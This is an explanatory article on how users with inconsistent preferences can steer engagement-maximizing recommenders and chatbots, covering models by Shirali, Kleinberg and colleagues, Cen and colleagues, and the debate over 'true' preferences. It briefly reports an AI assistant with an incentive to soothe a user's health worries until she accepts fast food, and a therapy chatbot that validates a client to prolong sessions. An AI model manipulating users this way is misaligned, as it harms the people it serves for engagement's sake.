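# How users with inconsistent preferences can steer adaptive algorithms, and what it costs them

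## The problem: an algorithm that learns from choices the user regrets

Music players, video feeds and many chatbots are adaptive algorithms, which choose what to show or say next based on how the user has responded so far. They serve people well when those responses reflect what people want, which is often not the case. Someone watches or listens well past the point where she would rather have stopped, and the algorithm records the extra minutes as interest. A small body of research in computer science and economics covers whether such a user can steer the algorithm toward what she wants on reflection by being selective about what she responds to, and what she loses by trying.

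*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a person who opens a music player at work, wanting something calm. She picks a track, and the player continues from there on its own until she stops it and picks another. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention and ruin her concentration. When one of them comes on, she keeps listening. The platform earns more advertising money from the longer listening, but she benefits less than she would have from calm music. After work that evening, the singer may be just what she wants to hear.

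### How the loop goes wrong

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the interaction between a user and such a system as a repeated game. In each round, the platform offers an item, and the user responds by playing it through, skipping it or pressing a button. The platform then updates its estimate of what kind of user she is and uses that estimate to pick the next item. In the model, the update follows Bayes' rule, so each possible kind of user becomes more or less probable depending on how likely that kind of user was to respond as she did.

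An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the player starts the morning with even odds that the listener wants the singer or wants calm. People who want the singer let one of the singer's songs play on nine times in ten, while people who want calm do so three times in ten. If the listener lets one song play, Bayes' rule raises the estimated probability that she wants the singer from 50% to 75%, and a second song raises it to 90%. If she had skipped the first song, the estimate would have dropped to 12.5%. The 90% estimate may predict what she will do next quite well, but it is wrong about what she wants this morning.

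At each turn of the loop, the platform records engagement, meaning observable use such as watching, listening, clicking or continuing a conversation, and how long it lasts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, distinguishes engagement from retention (whether the user comes back), survey answers, and controls such as a "see less like this" button. It reports that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. The commercial reason is that this keeps people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over the next three months. The paper also cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's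 rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

### Reading wants off choices

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for treating behaviour as a guide to what people want. In the simplest version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option counts as at least as good as another for a person if she picks it when both are available. Recommender systems usually infer preferences in a similar way from watch time, views, likes and comments, according to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025).

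The method requires consistent choices. One standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out picking calm music over the singer one time and the singer over calm music another time, if both were available each time. The listener does roughly that within a morning. At nine she picks a calm track, and at twenty to ten she stays with the singer, though calm music is one tap away. Her choices conflict, and an observer can't tell from the choices alone which to act on.

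Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that one guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away. Refilling a salad bowl would be a fairly safe guess, but with chips a kind host who goes by what people eat can make matters worse. The same problem arises for the platform in the paper, which is assumed to care only about its users' welfare, because it sees their behaviour and has to infer their welfare from it.

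### Two decision-makers in one user

A user has inconsistent preferences when her behaviour in the moment departs from what she wants on reflection. Both theories model this by dividing the user into a reflective, forward-looking system 2 and an impulsive system 1 that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In Shirali's version, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 then controls how long the engagement lasts. So the listener's system 2 picks the starting track, and her system 1 determines how many more tracks she plays before stopping.

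The two systems are a modelling device, and the mathematics does not require two mechanisms in the brain. The names come from psychology, but Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose them "for evocativeness" and do not rely on the psychological connotations.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, so "true interests" in these models means what system 2 values. The economist Robert Sugden objects to treating one set of preferences as the true ones. In *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022), he imagines someone who has won a prize and can choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks attractive if she thinks of both sums as gains, but less so if she thinks of the €100 as already hers. Sugden argues that neither way of looking at the prize is an error, so it is a mistake to ask which of the resulting preferences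 is true and which is biased.

The objection is strong against anyone who wants to overrule the listener for her own good, but weaker against the study of steering. When she picks a calm track at nine, she is trying to get calm music, and we can study how hard it is for her to get it without deciding that her nine o'clock self is the real one. We do need that assumption to claim that she is better off if she succeeds.

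What she wants on reflection also varies with the occasion. Shirali models this with user types, which are groups of users with the same interests during a session. At work, the listener belongs to a type that gets more out of calm music, although she would listen to the singer for longer. In the evening, she belongs to a type that finds the singer both more gripping and more rewarding. At the start of a session, the algorithm has only a probability for each type. Even with her work type identified, an algorithm that maximises listening time would gain nothing by playing her anything but the singer, as long as she engages every time the singer comes up.

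### Responding with later items in mind

So far the listener has responded to each song without considering how her response affects later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call such a user naive. For each item Z, she chooses the behaviour B with the highest immediate payoff U(Z, B), whichever algorithm recommended the item. A strategic user changes her responses to influence what the algorithm offers later. One of the paper's examples is a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song she likes because she fears getting too many similar ones. Formally, a strategic user maximises her expected total payoff over T interactions, given how she believes the algorithm will respond. If T = 1, she behaves like a naive user. Her belief about the algorithm affects her behaviour even if it is mistaken.

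A user can behave strategically without having inconsistent preferences, and Cen and colleagues distinguish the two. For example, a listener with settled tastes might skip a song she enjoys to keep the mix varied. Shirali combines both features in one person, whose system 2 has to plan around a system 1 that will keep listening once it has started.

How far ahead system 2 plans depends on a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t interactions from now counts for γ^t of its full value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that an agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and values future rewards more strongly when γ is near 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of interactions ahead that the user takes into account. With γ = 0.8, it is 5. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021)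 uses the same relation in reverse, giving an agent that plans over τ steps a discount factor of 1 − 1/τ.

The horizon is a summary figure, and interactions beyond it still count. At γ = 0.8, the first five interactions carry about two thirds of the total weight, and the sixth counts for about a third of its value. The horizon is measured in interactions, not clock time. For the listener, one interaction is a starting track plus everything that plays after it until she stops, so five might fill a morning.

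People do not discount future rewards by a constant factor γ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. No constant γ produces both preferences, since the extra wait is one day in each case. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, can account for this pattern. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) also finds that a constant factor does not match how humans and animals value delayed rewards.

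If a user retraining her music player has a constant γ, her plan to skip the singer tomorrow will still seem worthwhile when tomorrow comes. But a user with the apple-eater's preferences can resolve every evening to skip the singer and decide every morning that it isn't worth the trouble. Shirali puts all the impulsiveness into system 1 and gives system 2 a constant γ, so the theory doesn't cover such failures, and real users may find steering harder than it predicts.

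In their earlier game-theoretic paper, Cen and colleagues don't use discounting. They assume that strategic users care about long-run outcomes, arguing that people think about how a platform uses their data without much regard for when the consequences arrive. That seems to describe someone carefully setting up a new account fairly well, but it leaves out the person who would like better recommendations and can't be bothered to work on them tonight. Any account of the burden of steering has to include that person too.

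### Who commits first

The order of play also matters. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower responds. In the game that Cen and colleagues study, the platform leads. It commits to a method for turning data into recommendations, and the user, who knows the method, decides how to behave.

Shirali reverses the order, so that users move first. They commit to habits, such as refusing the singer nine times out of ten at work, and the algorithm makes its best response to those habits. A user doesn't have to announce a habit for it to work as a commitment, because the platform has enough data on her and similar users to infer it. Shirali assumes this information is complete, and lists that as a simplification. Moving first is not enough by itself, Shirali finds. It should help users, because they can take the algorithm's response into account when choosing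 their habits, but a user who looks only a little way ahead can still end up serving the algorithm's objective.

### Conflicting aims, conflicting choices and changing preferences

A platform's aims may differ from the user's. If the player earns money for each minute of listening, its owner has a reason to favour the singer whatever the listener wants, even if the listener has full control over how long she listens. But with that control, Shirali points out, she might need to do little more to steer the player than spend longer on what she prefers.

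The listener lacks that control. Her choices conflict, as the party guest's did, and such conflicts can mislead even a well-meaning platform.

Preferences can also change over time, partly under the algorithm's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. If Alice has changed her mind, someone has to decide whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences. Training the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction gives it an incentive to soothe her worries about health until she is content with the fast food. The paper compares eight definitions of success for such cases and finds that each either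 errs towards undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

Alice's second request might equally be a lapse that she regrets even as she makes it. A lapse and a real change of preference can look identical from outside, but in a lapse the old preference is still there. If asked, the listener who stays with the singer at twenty to ten would still say that she wanted calm music for work, which she would not say if her preference had really changed.

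Shirali assumes a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session and leaves evolving preferences to other work. The listener's switch to the singer in the evening is consistent with this assumption, since she will want calm music again at her desk the next morning. If months of listening to the singer had left her with no wish for calm music at work, her preferences would have evolved, which is the kind of change Carroll and colleagues study.

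Her position is hardest when she is in conflict with herself and the platform also earns from the conflict. Can she steer the algorithm if her reflective side controls whether she engages but not for how long? What does she lose by steering, when each time she refuses the singer she misses a song she would have got something out of? And for which users is better music later worth the loss now? Shirali answers the last question with a critical horizon, the shortest effective horizon at which steering is worth what the user gives up.

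## Theory: why longer use need not mean a happier user

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform designed to please its users can't tell from their behaviour how to do so. It selects content by how long people stay, and can end up showing them content that does them no good at all. Users may therefore have reason to steer even a well-meaning platform. A browser extension that re-ranked a feed on a user's behalf would have the same problem if it relied only on her activity.

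### Wanted and unwanted items

Suppose the listener opens a video app on her lunch break. Each video is worth v on average to her system 2 until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. After each video, system 2 wants more with probability q and has had enough with probability 1 − q. She could also spend the time on an outside option, such as a walk, which is worth W. A video that system 2 wants therefore leaves her better off by v − W on average, while each video after it has had enough leaves her worse off by W.

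System 1 reacts faster. With probability p, the video she has just watched appeals to system 1, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides only when the video does not appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after the urge to eat one more potato chip, and q its "span".

While she still wants to watch, system 1 makes no difference, because system 2 would have gone on anyway. It matters once she has had enough. If the last video she wanted didn't appeal to system 1, she can leave at once. Otherwise she watches another, and keeps watching until a video fails to appeal to system 1. On average, a session contains 1/(1 − q) videos that she wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) that she didn't. Her expected net utility from opening the app is

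(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected total, counting the unwanted videos, is at least zero. The user doesn't have to know p or q for this, but she does need an accurate idea of how much she gets out of a typical session.

For example, let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She then wants five videos on average, which together leave her 2.5 better off. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

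| Moreishness p | Unwanted videos | Videos per session if she opens the app | Net utility if she opens the app | Videos per session that the platform observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 | 0 |

Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 would lengthen her average session from six videos to nine and turn a gain of 1.5 into a loss of 1.5. She breaks even at p = 5/7 (about 0.71), where a session averages 7.5 videos. Above that she stops opening the app, so the platform never observes the nine-video sessions.

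### Sudden quitting

Sessions get longer as p rises to 5/7, so every increase up to that point looks to the platform's operators like an improvement. Above 5/7, she stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. A platform that uses experiments to find the longest sessions therefore leaves her no better off than if she had not come. The researchers compare this with people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts after using a platform heavily.

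How abruptly she quits depends on the assumptions. In the basic model, her interest in the next video stays constant until it vanishes. The paper also analyses a version where each video is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. In that version, System 2 will leave at the first opportunity after a certain point in the session. As p rises, this cut-off comes earlier, and session length climbs, drops when the cut-off moves, and climbs again. The platform may therefore see her cut back several times before she quits.

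Quitting also depends on her knowing her own p. If she believed p was 0.5 when it was 0.8, she would expect to gain 1.5 from each session but would lose 1.5 on average. She would keep coming back as long as she believed this, and the platform would observe nine-video sessions with no sign that anything was wrong. The model leaves out such users, who are worse off than anyone in it.

Staying away protects her from a loss, but she also gives up the videos she did want. She has no better option in this model, because the mix of videos stays the same however she responds. In Shirali's model, the algorithm adapts to her habits, so she can steer it.

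### The content manifold

A platform usually can't change p without changing other parameters too. It chooses content features, such as genre, and each choice comes with its own combination of moreishness, span and value. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations available to a platform its content manifold. Whether longer sessions are good for the user depends on the shape of this set and the direction in which the platform moves through it.

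The simplest case where session length is a good guide to utility is when content has no pull on system 1 and the platform can make it both more valuable and interesting for longer. Session length and utility then rise together.

Often, though, what appeals to system 1 is also more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose that more moreish videos are also worth more in the example above, with v = 1.5 + 0.8p. With p = 0, she watches five videos and gains 2.5. With p = 0.5, she watches six, one more than she wanted, but gains 3.5, so some moreishness is good for her. Past p = 0.5, her gain shrinks while her sessions keep getting longer. At p ≈ 0.86, she watches about 11 videos, gains nothing, and is about to quit. If v rose by less than 0.2p, any moreishness would make her worse off.

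The paper proves that if the content that maximises session length differs from the content that is best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value. A series of instructional videos has a long span and low value if one short video would have done. This second case can arise without System 1. With p = 0, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 while lowering v from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the average session to ten videos but cuts the user's gain from 2.5 to 2.

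A second theorem shows that maximising session length is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose that p is never above 0.05, that v is always within 0.02 of 1.5, and that a session with the content best for her lasts five videos. Then she loses at most 0.28, out of a possible gain of roughly 2.5, if she instead gets the content with the longest sessions. But a platform can't observe p and v, so it can't easily check whether it meets these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with a restaurant, which knows the nutritional content of its food.

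### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

Some design decisions affect the same quantities. Autoplay raises p because it gives system 2 fewer chances to take back control. A suggested break works like an item with low moreishness and low value. It changes little if the user still wants to watch, but if only system 1 is keeping her there, it gives system 2 a chance to end the session.

The effect of a feature therefore depends on the content around it, and the paper suggests using this to test how moreish the content is. If users often leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences depend on an assumption about how the feature affects the user, and that assumption can't come from the viewing data.

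Offering the user more choices has two opposing effects. In an extended version of the model, the user sees previews of several items and scans them in random order. She takes the first one that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 picks the most valuable item or leaves. More previews give system 2 a better selection, but they also make it less likely that system 2 gets to choose. If each preview has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 59% with four previews and 83% with eight.

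In the paper's calculations, a platform that maximises session length usually offers more choices than is good for the user, as one would expect, but there are exceptions. In one example, the user wants a single item, and items are worth either 1.011 or 1.05 to her, against an outside option of 1. With one item on offer, she always takes it. With two, she can be choosy, and she leaves if both are worth only 1.011, because the risk that system 1 will keep her there outweighs the tiny gain. She is better off with two choices, but she consumes about 0.77 items on average instead of 1.01, so a platform that maximises session length would offer only one.

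### Why session data can't separate the two systems

Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, each get 4 from a video they want, with W still at 1. Anna has q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, so on average she watches five videos she wants and one she doesn't. Ben has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, so he watches two he wants and four he doesn't. Both average six videos per session. Collecting more sessions would not help tell them apart by session length, because swapping p and q leaves the model's distribution of session lengths unchanged. Ten-video sessions, for example, are equally common for both. Both users keep coming back, but Anna gains 14 from an average session and Ben gains 2.

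A satisfaction survey after each session could tell Anna and Ben apart. According to the paper's formulas, Anna's utility rises with the length of her session, while Ben's is highest at three or four videos. Compared with staying away, a ten-video session raises Anna's utility by 23.7 and Ben's by only 0.3, and an eleven-video session leaves Ben worse off. In general, if q is greater than p, utility rises with session length once sessions are long enough, and if p is greater than q, it eventually falls.

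Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out what kind of content manifold they are on, and rely on engagement only where it agrees with the surveys. They don't propose replacing behavioural data with surveys, because platforms have far fewer survey answers than records of behaviour.

A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the gap between intended and actual use is p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate p from it. But minimising the gap would be a poor goal. People who never open the app have no regretted time, and in the example where moreish videos were also more valuable, the user was best off watching one more video than they had intended.

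A platform can also learn from its number of visitors, because rising moreishness first drives away the people with the best alternatives. If fewer people come but those who still do have longer sessions, the platform should suspect that its content is moreish, like chips. Likewise, if more users add break reminders to their feeds as a platform optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably not doing them good. The paper derives these signals from its model and doesn't test them on a real platform.

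### The same gap without any inner conflict

Engagement can be a poor guide to users' happiness even when they choose consistently. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items. She takes the one she values more, or neither if she has something better to do. Popular items have the same positive average value for every user, which is 1 in the main example. A niche item is worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, so its average value across users is zero. If one user in a hundred is a fan, for instance, the item is worth 99 to each fan.

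Engagement here means how often the user takes an item, so a fan who gets 99 from an item counts no more than someone who gets 1. With two popular items on offer, users already take one of them about 84% of the time, which leaves little room to raise engagement. If fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so the fans never discover them.

The paper compares this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item. After each choice, the policy updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to popular items only if that probability falls below its starting value. For a platform that looks far ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that considers only the current interaction, engagement falls by 10.6% and average utility rises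 by 29.3%.

These figures are for the limiting case in which fans of niche items are extremely rare, and those fans get almost all of the gain. Everyone else loses slightly while the platform learns what they like. The average gain stays large only because, in the model, niche items are worth more to each fan when there are fewer fans. Besbes and colleagues also simulate a platform that does not know the distribution of tastes. It offers each user a mix of items for a trial period and then follows the user's choices. This policy still raises utility substantially and barely reduces engagement when few users like the niche items and the platform looks far ahead.

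Their remedy works because a user's choices reveal what is good for her once she sees the right options. It would do little for the listener at her desk. She keeps listening whenever the singer comes up, so the policy would classify her as a fan and play the singer more. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future research, but their result means that a gap between engagement and satisfaction is not by itself evidence that users' preferences are inconsistent. A platform that found such a gap would still have to work out whether it was offering too little variety or too much tempting content.

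### Is system 2 the true self?

Kleinberg and colleagues count only what system 2 gets from Ben's sessions when they say he gains just 2. Sugden's objection to treating one set of preferences as the true ones comes from a longer dispute in economics. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this amounts to picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. System 2 in the model looks much like that agent, since it knows what it wants and correctly predicts what system 1 will do.

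One of their objections draws on the usual psychological account, in which the automatic processes of system 1 evolved before the reflective processes of system 2, which largely support them. On that account, there is no obvious reason to expect system 2 to produce a coherent set of preferences on its own. The objection only partly applies to Kleinberg and colleagues, who borrow the names without the psychology, but the system 2 in their model still has to get stable preferences from somewhere.

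The other objection, which doesn't depend on how the mind works, is that inconsistent choices don't prove that someone has a true preference which they are failing to act on. Suppose Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He might choose the same food wherever it stood if reasoning showed that it was better. But he could know everything about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit and still find that neither is better overall. He would then be making no error if he took whichever was at the front.

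The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify such a preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret also depends on the situation. In front of the mirror, Joe regrets eating the cake. But if he had been short of money at the cafeteria and had to settle for the fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake just as much. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self doesn't tell us which preference is the true one, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

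This is a problem for the surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Someone who has just put her phone down after an hour of videos is much like Joe in front of the mirror. She is thinking about what she gave up for that hour, and the pleasure is over. She might answer differently in the middle of a session, and neither moment is obviously the right one to ask. A platform that used such surveys would at least need to check whether users gave the same answers at other times.

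A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends the search for underlying preferences on other grounds. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how a person arrived at her attitudes, from structural rationality, which requires only that her attitudes be consistent with one another. On the structural view, we can ask what she would prefer if we removed the contradictions and changed as little else as possible, without assuming that an inner agent produces the answer. Suppose the listener intends to finish a piece of work, believes that this requires calm music, and still intends to stay with the singer. Dropping the last intention would remove the conflict between these attitudes.

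But giving up the work would do so too. The paper acknowledges that several repairs may be equally small, and that its account then doesn't determine which one reveals the person's preference. It also treats the repaired preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for her, not as the definition of it. The account is most convincing when one attitude conflicts with many others, as a habit of watching until two in the morning might conflict with someone's plans for her job, health and family. It is less useful for someone who is simply torn between a film and a book.

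Infante and colleagues concede that a model with two decision-makers is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or for a former user who deliberately avoids anything that might cause a relapse. People who set limits on an app and keep overriding them resemble the first, and people who delete an app to keep themselves from opening it resemble the second. For both groups, there is evidence beyond regret that system 2 represents their interests. The evidence is much weaker for someone who watches longer than she planned and never tries to do anything about it.

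Concluding that people overindulge doesn't always require treating the reflective self as the real one. *The Resolution Game* models a resolution as a compromise between two selves with different preferences, and evaluates it from the standpoint of an impartial self that regards both motives as equally legitimate. People break their resolutions too often by that standard as well.

Counting system 1's enjoyment changes the numbers in the video example. At p = 0.8, the user watches four unwanted videos on average, which reduce her net gain by 4, from 2.5 to −1.5. If each were worth 0.6 to her, they would reduce it by only 1.6, to 0.9. She would still quit, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and counts those videos as worthless. The model's predictions about her behaviour are therefore the same whichever system's preferences we count as hers, but if system 1's enjoyment counts,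 quitting makes her worse off.

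## Theory: how far ahead a user must plan to steer the algorithm

In the model Shirali presented at NeurIPS 2025, a user can turn down an offer to try to get a better one instead of quitting, but she then misses something she would have enjoyed. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how far ahead she looks.

### The rules of the game

A session at the listener's desk is a series of interactions, each with four steps:

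1. The music player offers a starting track.
2. Her system 2 accepts or refuses it.
3. If she accepts, her system 1 determines how many more tracks she plays before stopping.
4. The player records whether she accepted, updates its estimate of her type, and picks the next offer.

She earns a reward, r, each time she accepts an item, and r depends on the item but not on how long she listens. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because system 2 doesn't influence the length and r can be the average reward over the possible lengths. The platform's reward is how long she listens. Shirali points out that the framework also covers algorithms that maximise something else, such as users' approval.

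The player can offer two items. Item a, the singer, keeps everyone listening longer than item b, calm music. Type 1 users ("calm-seekers") get a larger reward from b, and type 2 users ("singer-seekers") get a larger reward from a. The listener is a calm-seeker at work and a singer-seeker in the evening.

Shirali's other example is a chatbot that charges per call and can operate in several modes. A student may benefit from a long educational conversation, which also earns the company more, but an engineer who wants a quick answer is better off with a short one. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating a client's feelings may keep him talking longer and delay his progress. The client's system 2 decides whether to talk to the chatbot in that mode, system 1 decides how long the conversation lasts, and the algorithm sets the default mode.

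A user's strategy is the probability f(a) that she accepts the singer and the probability f(b) that she accepts calm music. Each type of user commits to a strategy, and the algorithm makes its best response to all of them, given how common each type is. To rule out odd cases, Shirali assumes that users always accept the item they like best, and that they turn down the other item either never or often enough to make it less profitable to offer.

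Suppose the singer leads to ten songs on average when accepted, and calm music leads to five. A user who wants calm music but accepts the singer 60% of the time still gives the platform an average of six songs per offer of the singer, more than calm music would. She has to accept the singer less than half the time for calm music to become the better offer for the platform.

### The algorithm's rule

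According to Shirali's Theorem 4.1, the algorithm's best response is to give each type a weight, h, multiply it by the current probability that the user belongs to that type, add up the results, and offer the singer if the total is zero or more. Otherwise it offers calm music.

The weight is the extra listening the algorithm can expect from a type if it starts with the singer instead of calm music, and in either case switches when the user refuses. If L(a) and L(b) are the average lengths and γ_A is the algorithm's own discount factor, then

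h = (1 − γ_A) / [(1 − γ_A f(a)) (1 − γ_A f(b))] × [f(a)L(a) − f(b)L(b)].

For example, if γ_A = 0.5, each interaction counts half as much as the one before, and an endless run of them counts as much as two interactions at full weight.

| User | Songs if the singer comes first (discounted) | Songs if calm music comes first (discounted) | Weight h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer-seeker who accepts both items | 20 | 10 | +10 |
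| Calm-seeker who always refuses the singer | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Calm-seeker who accepts both items | 20 | 10 | +10 |

If a calm-seeker refuses the singer, starting with the singer wastes one interaction. The algorithm then switches to calm music, but everything from there on counts half, which leaves 5 instead of 10. A calm-seeker who accepts both items has the same weight as a singer-seeker, because the algorithm can't tell them apart and would gain nothing by doing so.

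After each response, the algorithm updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and applies the same weights again. Suppose only one user in a hundred is a calm-seeker who refuses the singer. The player starts everyone on the singer. But singer-seekers never refuse the singer in this model, so a single refusal raises the probability that the listener is a calm-seeker from 1% to 100%, and she gets calm music for the rest of the session.

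### Calm music from the start

If there are enough calm-seekers, they don't have to sit through an opening offer of the singer at all. With the weights above, the player starts with calm music when 5 times the share of calm-seekers is at least 10 times the share of singer-seekers. Calm-seekers who always refuse the singer therefore have to make up at least two thirds of users. (At exactly two thirds, both openings are equally profitable, and the model lets the users have the one they prefer.)

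A larger majority can afford to be less strict. Let λ be the share of calm-seekers, m the total weight of everyone else, and x the probability with which calm-seekers accept the singer. They get calm music from the start if x is less than L(b)/L(a) and

λL(b) − m − x(λL(a) − γ_A m) ≥ 0.

If 80% of users are calm-seekers, m is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the condition becomes 4 − 2 − x(8 − 1) ≥ 0, so calm-seekers can accept the singer up to two times in seven. At 90%, the limit rises to about 41% of the time. Shirali calls the values of x that meet the condition the steerable set. If any value is in the set, zero is too. So if calm-seekers can't get calm music from the start by always refusing the singer, they can't get it by refusing less often.

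If the steerable set isn't empty, any strategy in it is a best choice for calm-seekers, however short-sighted they are (Theorem 5.1). They lose nothing by following their strategy, because the player never offers them the singer and they never have to refuse.

This makes the refusals a threat that nobody has to carry out. A short-sighted user wouldn't want to carry it out, because she would rather listen if the singer did come up. The model avoids this problem by assuming that users commit in advance. It also treats all users of one type as a single player with a single habit, so it doesn't explain how two thirds of listeners would come to adopt the same one. And a platform that infers habits from past behaviour would have trouble learning that people refuse the singer if it never offers them the singer.

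The two-thirds figure also depends on the algorithm's patience. If γ_A is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and singer-seekers always accept calm music, their weight rises from 10 to 50, while the weight of calm-seekers who refuse the singer stays at −5. Calm-seekers then need to make up 10/11 of users, or about 91%. Because everyone accepts calm music, the algorithm can't learn who wants what by starting with it. A patient algorithm does better by risking one refused offer than by playing calm music to singer-seekers for the rest of the session.

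Shirali notes that a more far-sighted algorithm may take fewer refusals to steer. That is true if the weight of the other users stays fixed, but in this example their weight grows with the algorithm's foresight, which can leave calm-seekers with no steerable set.

### When refusing pays

If calm-seekers are too few, the player opens with the singer, and the listener has to choose. She can accept the singer every time and get r(a) at each interaction. Or she can refuse once, get nothing now, and get r(b) at every later interaction. Refusing costs her r(a) once and gains her r(b) − r(a) each time after that. The later interactions have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), where γ is her own discount factor, so refusing pays only if

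γ/(1 − γ) × [r(b) − r(a)] > r(a).

This simplifies to γ > r(a)/r(b). In terms of her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), she has to look ahead more than

r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)]

interactions. This is the critical horizon.

Suppose calm music is worth 1 to her at work and the singer is worth 0.8. The critical horizon is then 1/0.2 = 5 interactions. If γ is 0.9, her horizon is 10, and refusing the singer once is worth 9 to her, while always accepting is worth 8. If γ is 0.5, her horizon is 2, and refusing is worth 1, while accepting is worth 1.6. At the critical horizon, where γ is 0.8, both are worth 4.

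Under Theorem 5.1, her best strategy when the steerable set is empty is to refuse the singer every time if her horizon is longer than the critical horizon, and never if it is shorter. With γ = 0.9, refusing nine times in ten is worth 8.99, slightly less than refusing every time, because it sometimes delays the refusal that causes the switch. If her horizon is too short for one refusal to be worthwhile, refusing occasionally isn't worthwhile either. The same threshold applies if she starts the session with a random item instead of one chosen by the algorithm.

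The horizon can correspond to very different lengths of time. If a therapy client gets a payoff of 0.8 from a validating conversation and 1 from a more demanding one, and talks to the chatbot once a week, he has to look more than five weeks ahead. This is partly because he has to give up a whole conversation to show what he wants. If he could show it by giving up less, such as by making an extra click, he wouldn't have to look so far ahead.

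### Short sessions and growing regret

The figure of five interactions also has a simpler meaning. Leave discounting aside and add up what the listener gets over a session:

| Interactions | Always accepts the singer | Refuses the singer once | Gets calm music from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 100 |

In a session of fewer than five interactions, even a perfectly patient listener shouldn't refuse. The model resets the player's estimate of what she wants at the start of each session, so a refusal on Monday doesn't help her on Tuesday. If she has a one-in-five chance of stopping for the day after each interaction, her discount factor is multiplied by 0.8. With γ = 0.9, her effective factor would be 0.72 and her horizon about 3.6 interactions, too short to make refusing worthwhile. If a real player retained what it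 learned about her weekday-morning preferences, she could recover the loss from one refusal over many sessions.

The listener who refuses once stays exactly 1 behind someone who got calm music from the start, however long the session, while the listener who always accepts the singer falls another 0.2 behind with every interaction. Shirali measures a strategy's shortfall as regret, the total undiscounted reward a user would have earned with a perfectly far-sighted strategy minus what she earned with her own. When the player opens with the singer, the regret of a listener who always accepts is 3 after 20 interactions and 19 after 100, and it keeps growing.

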